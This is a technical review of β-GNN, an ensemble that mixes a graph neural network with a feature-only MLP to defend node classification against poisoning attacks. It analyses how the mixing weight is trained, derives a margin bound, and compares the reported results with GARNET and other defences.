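This has the same form as adversarial training. In the experiments, however, Nettack or Metattack changed the graph before training, and Aslan and colleagues describe no further search for harmful edges during it. As described, training therefore only minimises the loss on whatever graph it receives.

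The method adds little computation. Training time grows in proportion to the numbers of edges and nodes, and β-GNN, unlike Pro-GNN, does not need a matrix with an entry for every pair of nodes.

### How training sets β

Let *g* be the probability that the GNN gives a node's true label and *m* the probability that the MLP gives it. If the outputs are probabilities, the cross-entropy loss for that node is −log(β*g* + (1 − β)*m*), and its gradient is

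$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \beta} = -\,\frac{g-m}{\beta g+(1-\beta)m}.$$

Gradient descent moves β in the opposite direction to the gradient. For β = 0.5, *g* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.8, the gradient is 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower β to about 0.43. Whenever the GNN gives the true label a higher probability than the MLP does, the gradient is negative and β rises.

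The training loss adds up many nodes, which can pull β in different directions. Suppose there are 100 labelled nodes and the MLP gives the true label 0.6 on all of them. The GNN gives it 0.9 on 80 nodes and 0.2 on the other 20. With both models held fixed, the pulls balance when

$$80\cdot\frac{0.3}{0.6+0.3\beta} = 20\cdot\frac{0.4}{0.6-0.4\beta},$$

which gives β = 0.8. Now suppose an attacker poisons the graph, so that the GNN gives the true label 0.2 on 40 nodes instead of 20. The balance moves to β = 0.1. β can therefore react strongly to an attack, at least when the attack makes the labelled nodes harder for the GNN.

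The example also contradicts a claim in *β-GNN*. Aslan and colleagues derive the gradient for a single sample and conclude that, if the two models' predictions differ, the gradient of the loss with respect to β is zero only when its gradient with respect to the prediction is zero. For many loss functions, this means that the prediction equals the true label. The claim is false when β is trained on many nodes. On the clean graph above, β stops at 0.8, where the ensemble gives the true label a probability of only 0.84 on 80 nodes and 0.28 on the rest. The claim can also fail for one node. If the GNN's output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the MLP's is (0.5, 0, 0.5) and the true class is the first, the ensemble gives that class 0.5 whatever β is, so changing β doesn't affect the loss even though the models disagree.

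The β that minimises cross-entropy may not maximise accuracy either. If the task has two classes, the MLP in the example classifies all 100 nodes correctly, though with little confidence. Any β below 0.25 would give 100% accuracy on the clean graph, but training settles at 0.8, where accuracy is 80%, because greater confidence on 80 nodes lowers the loss by more than the errors on the other 20 raise it.

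The equation doesn't keep β between 0 and 1. If the MLP gives every labelled node's true class a higher probability than the GNN does, the gradient is positive at every β in that range, so training could push β below zero. Aslan and colleagues mention gradient clipping, which limits the size of each step, but no limit on β itself. A common solution is to compute β by passing a learned number through a sigmoid function, whose output always lies between 0 and 1.

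### Training labels are a poor guide to β

β depends on how well each model fits the labelled nodes, which can differ from how well it classifies new ones. In the split that Aslan and colleagues use, Cora has about 250 training papers and 1,433 features per paper. With so many features, an MLP can probably memorise most of the labels. If the MLP in the previous example gave the true label 0.95 on all 100 training nodes, it would beat the GNN on every one of them and β would fall to zero, even if the MLP were much less accurate on the test nodes. A low β can therefore be a sign of overfitting instead of an attack.

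Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, encountered this problem with image classifiers. They mixed a standard classifier with a robust one trained on attacked images. Under attack, the robust classifier's accuracy was 93.01% on the training images but 45.55% on the test images. The training data was therefore a misleading guide to when to rely on the robust classifier. Bai and colleagues used a small network to set the weight for each image and changed its loss function to correct for the mismatch.

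Statisticians usually avoid the problem by fitting the weights to predictions for data that the models haven't seen. This is called stacking. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) extends it from averages of point estimates to averages of whole probability distributions. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) gives the objective for any number of models. For a GNN and an MLP with weights β and 1 − β, it amounts to

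$$\max_{0\le\beta\le 1}\;\sum_{i}\log\big(\beta\,g_{-i}+(1-\beta)\,m_{-i}\big),$$

where *g*₋ᵢ and *m*₋ᵢ are the probabilities that the two models give to the true label of node *i* after learning from all the other labels. This is the same objective as for β-GNN, except that β-GNN's models have already learned from the labels on which they are compared. Leaving out one label at a time would mean training about 250 times on Cora. A cheaper option would be to fit β on the validation nodes, which make up another 10% of the graph.

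Aslan and colleagues tune each model's settings on the validation nodes of the clean graphs, and they report the test accuracy from the point in training with the highest validation accuracy. Choosing that point helps if β drifts too far late in training, because they then use an earlier value, but it can't help if β never reaches a good value.

Fitting β to the training labels also limits how it can respond to a targeted attack. In the Nettack experiments, the loss doesn't include the targets because they are in the test set. β changes only if the new edges also affect the GNN's predictions for labelled nodes, for example when an attacker connects a target to one of them. Attacking a handful of targets should therefore barely change β, however badly the GNN misclassifies them.

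### Training the two models together

Joint training also changes what the GNN and the MLP learn. For each node, the gradient for a model's parameters is the one it would have if the model trained alone, multiplied by the model's share of the ensemble's probability for the true label. The GNN's share is

$$\frac{\beta g}{\beta g+(1-\beta)m}.$$

With β = 0.5, *g* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.8, the GNN's share is 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the MLP's is two thirds. The node therefore has less effect on the GNN, even though the GNN is the model that misclassified it.

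This could help under poisoning. If false edges make a labelled node hard for the GNN to classify but the MLP classifies it well, training changes the GNN's parameters less to fit that node. Metattack does most of its damage by making the GNN learn bad parameters, so reducing the influence of such nodes might limit the harm.

Training the two models together also has disadvantages. When β falls, the GNN's share falls on every node, so it may learn more slowly, which can push β down further. The final value of β then depends partly on which model learned faster at the start. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, weaken this effect. The MLP has a similar problem on a clean homophilous graph. If the GNN gives the true label a probability of 0.95 and the MLP gives it 0.3, the MLP's share at β = 0.5 is only 24%, so the MLP learns little from nodes that it misclassifies but the GNN classifies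 correctly. If an attacker later changes the edges, the ensemble has to rely on an MLP that may be worse than one trained alone.

Work on other ensembles gives some reason for concern about joint training. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles of ImageNet classifiers whose networks were each trained on their own loss, with the outputs averaged afterwards, to ensembles whose networks were trained together on the loss of the average. Separate training was better for all eight network designs. With five ResNet-18 networks, accuracy was 68.1% after separate training and 62.7% after joint training. With three DenseNets, it was 70.6% and 60.8%.

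Jeffares and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call learner collusion. The ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members minus a term for how much they differ, so joint training rewards differences. The networks can easily create differences by shifting their outputs in opposite directions, since the shifts cancel in the average. The shifts cancel less well on new data. If the GNN and the MLP in β-GNN developed such shifts, an attack on the edges would change the GNN's output, which would then no longer offset the MLP's shift.

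β-GNN may suffer less from this than the ImageNet ensembles did. Its two models have different inputs, so they differ anyway, and β isn't fixed. But Deng and colleagues also had trouble training a GNN and an MLP together. In their method each model learns partly from the other's predictions, and the very different predictions pulled the training in two directions. They fixed this by alternating which model learned faster. An obvious test for β-GNN would be to train the two models separately and fit only β afterwards, but Aslan and colleagues don't report one.

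### When changed edges cannot matter

After training, a confident MLP can make the edges irrelevant to a node's prediction. Let *M* be the MLP's margin, which is its probability for the true class minus its highest probability for any other class. The worst the GNN can do is give the true class a probability of 0 and a wrong class a probability of 1, for a margin of −1. The ensemble's margin is therefore at least

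$$(1-\beta)M - \beta,$$

which is positive if

$$M > \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

If a node meets this condition, the ensemble classifies it correctly whatever the edges are. The guarantee holds for any GNN, attack method and number of changed edges, even if the attacker knows the whole model. It assumes that the outputs are probabilities and that the node's features, the MLP's parameters and β stay fixed.

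| β | MLP margin required | MLP probability required with two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | impossible |

At β = 0.5, even a completely certain MLP can only tie with the worst possible GNN output. At higher values of β, a confidently wrong GNN always determines the ensemble's prediction.

Bai and colleagues proved the same bound for their image classifiers. Their α is the weight on the robust model, so it corresponds to 1 − β, and their condition is a margin of at least (1 − α)/α. They also point out that the bound can't be improved without knowing more about the vulnerable model, because with any smaller margin, some output of that model would change the prediction. For a real GNN, the bound may still be pessimistic, because an attacker with a limited budget often can't push its output all the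 way to 0 and 1.

The bound gives a way to test robustness without running an attack. For a trained ensemble, the share of test nodes whose MLP margin exceeds β/(1 − β) is a lower limit on accuracy under any later change to the edges. This guaranteed accuracy can't exceed the MLP's own accuracy, which was about 62% on Cora and 84% on Pubmed in the experiments by Aslan and colleagues, so the guarantee could be much more useful on Pubmed.

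The same arithmetic limits the GNN's ability to correct the MLP. If the MLP's probability for a wrong class exceeds its probability for the true class by more than β/(1 − β), the ensemble is wrong even when the GNN gives the true class a probability of 1. At β = 0.1, this threshold is about 0.11. A low β therefore protects the nodes that the MLP classifies correctly but leaves most of the MLP's errors uncorrected.

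### Probabilities or logits

The guarantee does not hold if the ensemble averages logits, the scores a network produces before they are turned into probabilities, because logits have no upper or lower limit. Suppose the MLP's logits for two classes are (2, 0), which give the true class a probability of 0.88. The attacked GNN's logits are (0, 20), and β is 0.1. The averaged logits are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for the true class and 0.1 × 20 = 2 for the other class, so the ensemble is wrong. Averaging probabilities instead would give the true class 0.79, and the ensemble would be correct.

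Many GNN implementations output log-probabilities, which cause the same problem. For each node, these differ from the logits only by a constant shared across classes, so averaging them gives the same prediction as averaging logits.

Aslan and colleagues say that β weights the GNN's "output layer embeddings", which could mean either kind of output. Anyone relying on the margin bound would have to check which one the code uses. If the ensemble averages logits, a GNN with large scores can dominate it even when β is small, so the same β could give GCN, GAT and GPRGNN different amounts of influence. The gradient would also differ, because it would depend on the models' scores for every class, not only on *g* and *m*.

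Bai and colleagues compared the two options for image classifiers and found that averaging probabilities gave a better combination of clean and attacked accuracy. This fits the argument that a bounded output can do only limited damage.

### One weight for every node

Even with a well-chosen β, the ensemble can't always classify an attacked node correctly without misclassifying an unattacked one. The table gives an example with two classes and two nodes, showing each model's probability for the true class.

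| Node | GNN | MLP | Ensemble, β = 0.1 | Ensemble, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.55 (correct) | 0.35 (wrong) |
| Not attacked | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.45 (wrong) | 0.65 (correct) |

The attacked node needs β below 0.2 and the other node needs β above 0.2, so no single value works for both. As with the defences that delete edges, protecting one node harms another.

The conflict arises because the MLP is equally confident when it is right and when it is wrong, giving 0.6 to the class it predicts in both cases. Suppose it instead gives 0.9 to the true class of the attacked node, which raises its confidence without changing its prediction. The ensemble then classifies that node correctly when β is below 0.5, so any β between 0.2 and 0.5 works for both nodes. With β = 0.4, the ensemble gives the true class 0.58 on the attacked node and 0.60 on the other.

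The MLP's calibration matters because rescaling a model's confidence can change which model determines the ensemble's prediction, although it normally leaves the accuracy of a single model unchanged. A model is well calibrated if its predictions are right about as often as its probabilities imply. For example, predictions it makes with a probability of 0.9 should be right about 90% of the time.

Bai and colleagues measured how confident their image classifiers were on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows the average gap between the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up. The attack is projected gradient descent, which here makes small changes to pixels.

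| Classifier | Clean, when right | Clean, when wrong | Attacked, when right | Attacked, when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Robust | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

On clean images, the robust classifier is much less confident when it is wrong, so the standard classifier can correct many of its errors. Under attack, the robust classifier is still confident when it is right. Its median gap on the attacked images it classified correctly was 0.93. By the margin bound, that is enough to outweigh the standard classifier for any β up to 0.48. Accordingly, the mixture's accuracy under attack rose quickly from near zero to over 30% once the robust classifier had about half the weight. The robust classifier alone reached 44%.

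In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) deliberately widened the gap between right and wrong predictions by passing the robust classifier's scores through a nonlinear function with three adjustable parameters before mixing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the mixture was 7.86 points more accurate on clean images than the best single robust model and only 0.87 points less accurate under attack.

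Dividing all the scores by a constant, called the temperature, is simpler but helps little here. If, for example, the MLP gives the predicted class 0.7 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, then with the two GNN outputs from before, any β between 0.20 and 0.33 classifies both nodes correctly. Halving the temperature raises the MLP's probabilities to 0.84 and 0.69. The range moves to between 0.32 and 0.46 but hardly widens, because the MLP's wrong predictions become more confident too. A nonlinear function could raise 0.7 to 0.9 and leave 0.6 unchanged, which would widen the range to between 0.2 and 0.5.

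It isn't clear how far these results carry over to graphs. An MLP has an advantage over the robust image classifier because changed edges don't alter the MLP's input. But it may be poorly calibrated after training on a few hundred nodes, and Aslan and colleagues report its accuracy but not its confidence. MixedNUTS also assumes that whenever the robust classifier is right on clean data, the standard one is right too. In the counts by Deng and colleagues, this assumption fails for 5% of the nodes on Cora and 15% on UAI, so the MLP can also improve the ensemble's accuracy on a clean graph.

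The two-node conflict would disappear if each node had its own weight. Bai and colleagues tried this for images, and several graph methods do something similar, but β-GNN uses one β for all nodes.

### Poisoning and evasion

β can react to poisoning because the model trains on the changed graph. Under evasion, β keeps the value that suited the clean graph.

In the example with 100 nodes, β is 0.8 after training on the clean graph. If an attacker then misleads the GNN on 40 nodes, β stays at 0.8 and the ensemble gives the true class a probability of only 0.28 on each of them. With two classes, it misclassifies all 40, so its accuracy is 60%. If the same attack had come before training, β would have been 0.1 and the ensemble would have classified every node correctly. The MLP's predictions are the same in both cases, but when β is 0.8 they have too little weight to correct the GNN's errors.

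Aslan and colleagues test only poisoning because they consider it generally harder to defend against, but evasion may be harder for their ensemble. When Ngo and colleagues ran Nettack on a GCN, evasion did nearly as much damage as poisoning. Since β doesn't change after training, it can't be used to detect an evasion attack.

An MLP trained alone never depends on the edges, but in β-GNN the MLP trains on a loss that includes the GNN's output. An attacker who poisons the graph by changing edges before training can therefore indirectly influence the MLP's parameters. Since the margin bound applies only once β and these parameters are known, it can't be used before training to predict how a poisoned model will perform.

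The simplest way to prepare the ensemble for evasion is to fix β at a low value, such as 0.3, so that the bound protects every node on which the MLP is right by more than 0.43. On Cora this could lower clean accuracy a lot, because GraphSAGE is right and the MLP wrong on 29% of the papers, and the GNN could no longer correct the MLP's most confident errors. Another option is to carry out the maximisation in the written objective by attacking the graph during training, so that β reflects how the GNN performs under attack. That would need much more computation, and β would depend on the attack used.

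It takes less compute to keep both models fixed and refit only β, a single number, whenever the graph changes, using labelled nodes that neither model trained on. If the ensemble combines the models' probabilities, the loss has a single minimum unless both models give the same probability for every true label. β could fall after an untargeted evasion attack, because the attack would affect some of those labelled nodes. It would hardly change after a targeted attack on a few unlabelled nodes, because their errors don't enter the loss.

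## What did the experiments with β-GNN show?

Adding an MLP made the GNN more accurate in 66 of the 84 attacked settings that Aslan and colleagues tested. The gains reached 14 points on Pubmed and 11 on Cora, but were mostly under three points on Chameleon and Squirrel. β-GNN also beat four other defences, partly because it used a stronger GNN than they did. The value of β often differed between clean and attacked graphs, but there is little evidence that it could be used to detect attacks.

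### Attacks, targets and noise

Aslan and colleagues tested three backbones, GCN, GAT and GPRGNN, on the four graphs described earlier. They trained on 10% of the nodes, validated on another 10% and tested on the remaining 80%. Each result is an average over ten training runs. Both attacks poisoned the graph. Metattack changed 10% or 20% of all edges, and Nettack changed one to five edges per target.

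For Nettack, the experiments reused attacked graphs from earlier work, including *GARNET*. On Cora and Pubmed, the targets are test papers with more than ten edges. The targets have 20 to 50 edges on Chameleon and 20 to 140 on Squirrel. A few added edges should affect such nodes less than most. In the averaging example, five added edges can't change the prediction for a node with 11 neighbours, though real neighbours agree less than those in the example.

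The Nettack experiments also have few targets. Every Nettack result on Cora is a multiple of 1/830, which implies 83 targets and ten runs. The 83 targets are about 4% of the test papers, and each accounts for 1.2 points of accuracy. The same reasoning gives 186 targets on Pubmed, 82 on Chameleon and 110 on Squirrel.

The attacks never change the MLP's input, so the variation in its accuracy gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. Across the clean graph and the five attacked ones, its accuracy ranged from 58.67% to 60.72% on the Cora targets and from 28.18% to 31.18% on the Squirrel targets. Differences of two or three points under Nettack may therefore mean little. The Metattack results cover the whole test set and are steadier, with the MLP's accuracy varying by at most 1.3 points on any graph.

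### Accuracy under the strongest attacks

The table shows accuracy with five edges changed per target under Nettack and 20% of edges changed under Metattack. "+ MLP" marks the ensemble.

| Graph and attack | MLP | GCN | GCN + MLP | GAT | GAT + MLP | GPRGNN | GPRGNN + MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Nettack | 60.24% | 52.77% | 63.98% | 55.06% | 59.04% | 60.48% | 65.06% |
| Pubmed, Nettack | 85.75% | 68.87% | 83.12% | 71.67% | 84.30% | 77.31% | 83.87% |
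| Chameleon, Nettack | 47.80% | 61.46% | 61.10% | 64.51% | 62.56% | 63.54% | 65.37% |
| Squirrel, Nettack | 28.27% | 29.55% | 28.82% | 21.82% | 28.64% | 42.55% | 44.45% |
| Cora, Metattack | 63.30% | 58.73% | 68.56% | 60.60% | 70.26% | 69.15% | 74.75% |
| Pubmed, Metattack | 84.34% | 77.17% | 86.34% | 76.36% | 85.18% | 86.72% | 86.81% |
| Chameleon, Metattack | 48.34% | 51.51% | 52.71% | 48.75% | 50.61% | 59.61% | 60.28% |
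| Squirrel, Metattack | 33.78% | 42.65% | 42.97% | 39.29% | 39.43% | 43.17% | 44.05% |

The largest gain was on Pubmed under Nettack, where adding the MLP raised the GCN's accuracy from 68.87% to 83.12%. On Cora under Metattack, it raised accuracy from 58.73% to 68.56%. Both ensembles were still much less accurate under attack than on the clean graphs, where they scored 92.53% on Pubmed and 83.18% on Cora.

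The gains on Cora and Pubmed were smaller when the attack was weaker. When the attack changed one edge per target on Cora, adding the MLP raised the GCN's accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 11.2 points when it changed five. With GAT on Cora, the ensemble was one to two points less accurate than GAT alone when the attack changed one or two edges per target.

On Chameleon and Squirrel under Nettack, the ensemble with a GCN was sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the GCN alone, as would be expected from chance. Adding the MLP raised GPRGNN's accuracy on Chameleon by 1.8 to 4.6 points at every budget. It also raised GAT's accuracy on Squirrel, but only to about the MLP's own 28%, which is not far above the 20% expected from random guessing among five classes.

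Nettack may also be a weak test on Squirrel and Chameleon. Ngo and colleagues compared attacks on ElasticGNN, a GNN designed to be robust. With five edges per target, Nettack caused errors on 22.8% of the targets on Squirrel and 8.7% on Chameleon, while FGA, an attack that picks edges by their gradient, caused errors on 42.7% and 30.1%. In the β-GNN experiments, Nettack lowered the accuracy of GPRGNN on Squirrel by only 2.5 points, so the ensemble had little lost accuracy to recover.

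The Metattack results on Pubmed need similar caution. The attacked graph probably comes from a less computationally demanding approximation of Metattack, which did little more damage than random changes made with knowledge of the labels.

### The MLP on its own

When Nettack changed four or five edges per target on Pubmed, the MLP alone beat all three ensembles, scoring 85.75% with five edges changed. Someone who knew about the attack would therefore have done better to use only the MLP, which ignores the graph.

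In practice, users wouldn't know whether the graph had been attacked. On the same targets in the clean graph, the ensemble with a GCN scored 92.53% and the MLP scored 85.91%. By the calculation used earlier to compare two classifiers, the MLP has the higher average accuracy only if the graph is under such an attack more than about 72% of the time.

An ensemble with β = 0 would have matched the MLP. The learned β must therefore have given the GNN too much influence over predictions for the targets, unless joint training had weakened the MLP. This is unsurprising because the training loss doesn't include errors on the targets.

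On Cora under Metattack, the MLP scored 63.30%, and each of the three ensembles was at least five points more accurate than both the MLP and its own backbone. This is the best evidence that the ensemble does more than switch to the MLP. It also fits the counts by Deng and colleagues, which showed that a GNN on attacked Cora and an MLP often misclassified different papers.

### Accuracy on clean graphs

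Aslan and colleagues claim that β-GNN improves robustness "without sacrificing clean data performance". The table shows each backbone's accuracy on the whole test set of the clean graphs, first alone and then with the MLP.

| Backbone | Cora | Pubmed | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.64% → 83.18% | 87.14% → 87.76% | 67.37% → 64.90% | 58.40% → 59.58% |
| GAT | 83.71% → 83.47% | 85.65% → 87.15% | 65.25% → 61.88% | 46.04% → 42.67% |
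| GPRGNN | 83.69% → 83.51% | 88.43% → 88.37% | 68.84% → 68.82% | 53.79% → 53.94% |

The claim holds on Cora and Pubmed, where no ensemble lost more than half a point, and for GPRGNN on all four graphs. But the ensemble lost 2.5 points with a GCN on Chameleon, and 3.4 points with GAT on both Chameleon and Squirrel. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain these three losses, which are at least four times their standard error.

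Most of the rival defences lost far more accuracy on these two graphs, but Pro-GNN lost only 0.8 points on Chameleon, so keeping every edge doesn't guarantee the smallest loss. β-GNN may have lost more there because the MLP is 19 points less accurate than the GCN, so giving it any weight could reduce accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is 25 points on Squirrel, where the ensemble with a GCN gained accuracy.

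### Comparison with other defences

Aslan and colleagues also compared β-GNN with GCN-SVD, GCN-Jaccard, RGCN and Pro-GNN. β-GNN was the most accurate on all four graphs under the strongest version of each attack. However, it used GPRGNN as its backbone, while the other methods all build on a GCN. The next table shows the results for Metattack with 20% of edges changed, and adds GPRGNN without a defence and β-GNN with a GCN. "Memory" means the method ran out of memory.

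| Model | Cora | Pubmed | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 58.73% | 77.17% | 51.51% | 42.65% |
| GCN-SVD | 61.45% | memory | 37.72% | 23.01% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 74.07% | 78.08% | 48.03% | 34.30% |
| RGCN | 57.71% | memory | 41.93% | 28.79% |
| Pro-GNN | 57.11% | memory | 54.88% | 30.05% |
| β-GNN with GCN | 68.56% | 86.34% | 52.71% | 42.97% |
| GPRGNN, undefended | 69.15% | 86.72% | 59.61% | 43.17% |
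| β-GNN with GPRGNN | 74.75% | 86.81% | 60.28% | 44.05% |

On Pubmed, Chameleon and Squirrel, GPRGNN beat every rival defence even without the MLP, and adding the MLP improved it by less than one point. One of GPRGNN's learned weights is for distance zero, meaning the node's own features. GPRGNN can therefore rely less on the edges when they are misleading, which may be why adding an MLP, which uses only the features, helped so little.

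With a GCN as the backbone, β-GNN had mixed results. GCN-Jaccard was 5.5 points more accurate than β-GNN on Cora, but β-GNN was 8.3 points more accurate on Pubmed, where GCN-Jaccard was the only other defence that ran. On Squirrel, β-GNN was much more accurate than the other defences but hardly more accurate than the undefended GCN. Under Nettack, β-GNN and GCN-Jaccard were almost equally accurate on Cora, at 63.98% and 64.10%, and β-GNN was 12.7 points more accurate on Pubmed.

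The competing defences may also have scored lower than they could have. Pro-GNN scored 57.11% on attacked Cora here, less than a GCN with no defence. *GARNET* reports 72.28% for Pro-GNN on Cora with the same attack budget, even though the undefended GCN did slightly worse there than in the β-GNN experiments. It also warns that Pro-GNN is very sensitive to its settings. Aslan and colleagues used the suggested settings, which may not have suited their graphs.

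*GARNET* also contains results for two of the methods that ran out of memory on Pubmed. Its experiments used graphics cards with up to 48 GB of memory, three times as much as the card used for β-GNN, and a less demanding version of Pro-GNN. With 20% of edges changed, GCN-SVD scored 84.30% and Pro-GNN 83.89%. Both scores are below that of β-GNN with a GCN, so β-GNN would probably have stayed ahead on Pubmed, but by about two points instead of eight.

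### A stronger rival

Aslan and colleagues took attacked graphs from the work on GARNET but didn't include that defence in their comparison. Like GCN-SVD, GARNET starts from the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix. It uses 50 of them to give each node a position, connects each node to its 30 or 50 nearest nodes, and then removes the less informative new edges. The GNN trains on the resulting graph, which stays sparse.

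Both defences were tested with GPRGNN on the same four graphs. The undefended GPRGNN had different accuracies in the two sets of experiments, so the table also shows each defence's gain over it.

| Graph and attack | GARNET | β-GNN | Gain from GARNET | Gain from β-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Nettack | 71.45% | 65.06% | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| Pubmed, Nettack | 89.52% | 83.87% | 12.5 | 6.6 |
| Chameleon, Nettack | 71.83% | 65.37% | 5.6 | 1.8 |
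| Squirrel, Nettack | 43.64% | 44.45% | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Cora, Metattack | 81.34% | 74.75% | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Pubmed, Metattack | 85.69% | 86.81% | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Chameleon, Metattack | 59.96% | 60.28% | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Squirrel, Metattack | 41.97% | 44.05% | 6.8 | 0.9 |

GARNET had higher accuracy than β-GNN in four of the eight cases and a larger gain in all eight. On the clean graphs, it never lowered GPRGNN's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. β-GNN therefore doesn't seem to be the best available defence, even for the backbone it uses.

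The comparison isn't exact. The two groups probably used the same Nettack graphs, but their Metattack graphs may differ. A defence can also gain more when the undefended model starts with lower accuracy, as GPRGNN did in GARNET's experiments on Chameleon and Squirrel under Metattack. GARNET also seems to have been tuned on lightly attacked graphs, whereas Aslan and colleagues tuned their models on clean graphs so that no model could adapt to the attacks in advance.

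The ensemble compares better with the older defences when they also use GPRGNN. *GARNET* reports that on Cora under Nettack, the method behind GCN-SVD raised GPRGNN's accuracy by 0.6 points and Pro-GNN by 0.9. β-GNN raised it by 4.6 points. On Chameleon and Squirrel, both older methods made GPRGNN less accurate under attack.

No independent replication of the β-GNN results was known as of October 2026, about 18 months after they were published. The code is public, so other researchers could check the results.

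### β as a sign of an attack

Aslan and colleagues suggest that β can also warn of an attack, because training should lower it when the edges become less reliable. They plotted β during training on Pubmed for all three backbones and both attacks. In most cases, the curve for the clean graph was distinguishable from the others. Under Metattack, the curves for graphs with 10% and 20% of their edges changed also differed for every backbone. The differences appeared early in training, so an operator could stop and investigate before it finished.

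GAT under Nettack was an exception. The curves for the clean and attacked graphs didn't clearly separate, even though the MLP raised GAT's accuracy from 71.67% to 84.30% with five changed edges per target. Aslan and colleagues suggest that GAT and the MLP combined in a more complex way, but a simpler explanation is that averaging with an MLP helps even if β doesn't react to the attack. They don't report a test with a fixed β, such as 0.5, which would show how much of the gain comes from learning the weight.

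The paper shows these curves only for Pubmed. It doesn't give a threshold for raising an alarm or the share of clean graphs that would trigger one, and it acknowledges that the curves for clean and attacked graphs can overlap.

A single value of β is hard to interpret without a clean graph for comparison. Besides overfitting, a low β could come from the choice of backbone, a clean graph whose edges carry little information, or a failed sensor. If the operator has a trusted copy of the same graph, they can find every change by comparing the two lists of edges, without training a model.

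β could be more useful for a graph that keeps changing, such as a record of each week's network traffic. The operator could train on 40 weeks of traffic believed to be clean and set the threshold so that only two of them trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate would then be about 5%. Suppose an attacker changes one weekly graph in 100, and the alarm detects 90% of these attacks. Out of 1,000 graphs, it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 50, so only about 15% of alarms would be real.

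### Why attacks on test nodes can change β

β separated the clean and attacked versions of Pubmed under Nettack for GCN and GPRGNN. This is unexpected because training fits β only to the labelled nodes, so an attack on a few test nodes should hardly affect it.

The likely reason is that the experiment attacked many nodes at once. If each ready-made graph contains the changes for all its targets, five changed edges for each of Pubmed's 186 targets add up to 930, or 2.1% of the graph's edges. On Cora, the changes add up to 415 edges, or 8.2%, which is close to the smaller Metattack budget.

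Some of these changes reach labelled nodes. About 10% of Pubmed's nodes have training labels, so if Nettack picks the nodes at the other ends of the new edges without regard to labels, about 93 of those nodes are labelled. Each target also has at least 11 original neighbours, about one of which is labelled. A GCN's second layer passes the changes from the target to that neighbour, which adds about 205 labelled nodes. In total, the attack alters the input for roughly 300 of the 1,972 training nodes, or 15%. The true number could be lower if targets share neighbours, or higher if they have many more than 11 each.

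An attacker who changes five edges around a single paper would affect only one or two training nodes. That is too few to change β noticeably, so the curves don't show that β could reveal an attack on one chosen node.

### Detecting individual edges

Other methods look for the changed edges themselves. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *EDoG*, describe a detector that gives every edge a suspicion score. It doesn't need a clean copy of the graph or any information about the attack. The final score combines three methods:

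- **Graph generation.** A model learns to predict which edge comes next as it rebuilds small parts of the graph, each consisting of a node and everything within two steps of it. Edges that the model considers unlikely are suspicious. Most of these small graphs contain no malicious edges, so the model mainly learns normal patterns.
- **Generation after filtering.** A simpler model first predicts how likely each edge is, and the detector removes the less likely half. The generation model then trains on the rest.
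- **Outlier detection.** The detector looks for edges whose endpoints have an unusual mix of classes among their neighbours. It uses this method only if the two nodes have more than six edges between them in total.

The outlier method is needed because added edges can make each other look normal. A single citation from a database paper to a neural network paper stands out. If an attacker adds ten such citations, each one fits in with the others, but the mix of topics around the database paper becomes unusual.

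Xu and colleagues tested the detector on Cora, Citeseer and a company's graph of transaction rules. They used the AUC to measure how well it ranked malicious edges above genuine ones, where guessing would give 0.5. They compared it with the Katz index, an older measure that counts the paths between two nodes and gives short paths more weight.

| Attack | EDoG | Katz index |
|---|---|---|
| One added edge | 0.86 | 0.85 |
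| Several edges added to the target | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Several edges added elsewhere | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Metattack, 5% added edges | 0.73 | 0.70 |

These AUCs are too low for deleting edges automatically. If the detector's scores for malicious and genuine edges follow normal distributions with the same spread, then at an AUC of 0.73, a threshold that flags 5% of genuine edges would catch only about 22% of malicious ones. If Metattack added 5% more edges to Cora, the detector would flag about 58 malicious edges and 271 genuine ones at that threshold. An analyst could still use the scores to decide which edges to inspect first.

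The detector did better when it used only the method best suited to the attack. On Cora, outlier detection reached an AUC of 0.91 for attacks that added edges directly to targets with more than ten edges. The Nettack experiments with β-GNN had similar targets on Cora, but an operator wouldn't normally know what kind of attack to expect.

Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker that could see the suspicion scores and chose only from the 25% of candidate edges that looked least suspicious. On Cora, the success rate of attacks with one added edge fell from 47.5% to 7.0%. This attacker only avoided suspicious edges and didn't search for the best way to fool the detector, so a stronger attack might succeed more often.

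No one has directly compared β and EDoG as detectors. Xu and colleagues tested EDoG only on added edges and evasion attacks, while the β-GNN experiments covered only poisoning. β might indicate that the edges have become less useful across the whole graph, while EDoG can point to particular edges and, for example, to the account that created them. EDoG requires several additional models, whereas β requires nothing extra once an ensemble is in use.

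### Running time and memory

Aslan and colleagues give the training time of β-GNN as proportional to

$$KMH + FNH,$$

where *K* is the number of layers, *M* the number of edges, *H* the number of hidden units, *F* the number of features and *N* the number of nodes. Memory grows with *M* + *NF*, which is the space needed to store the edges and the features.

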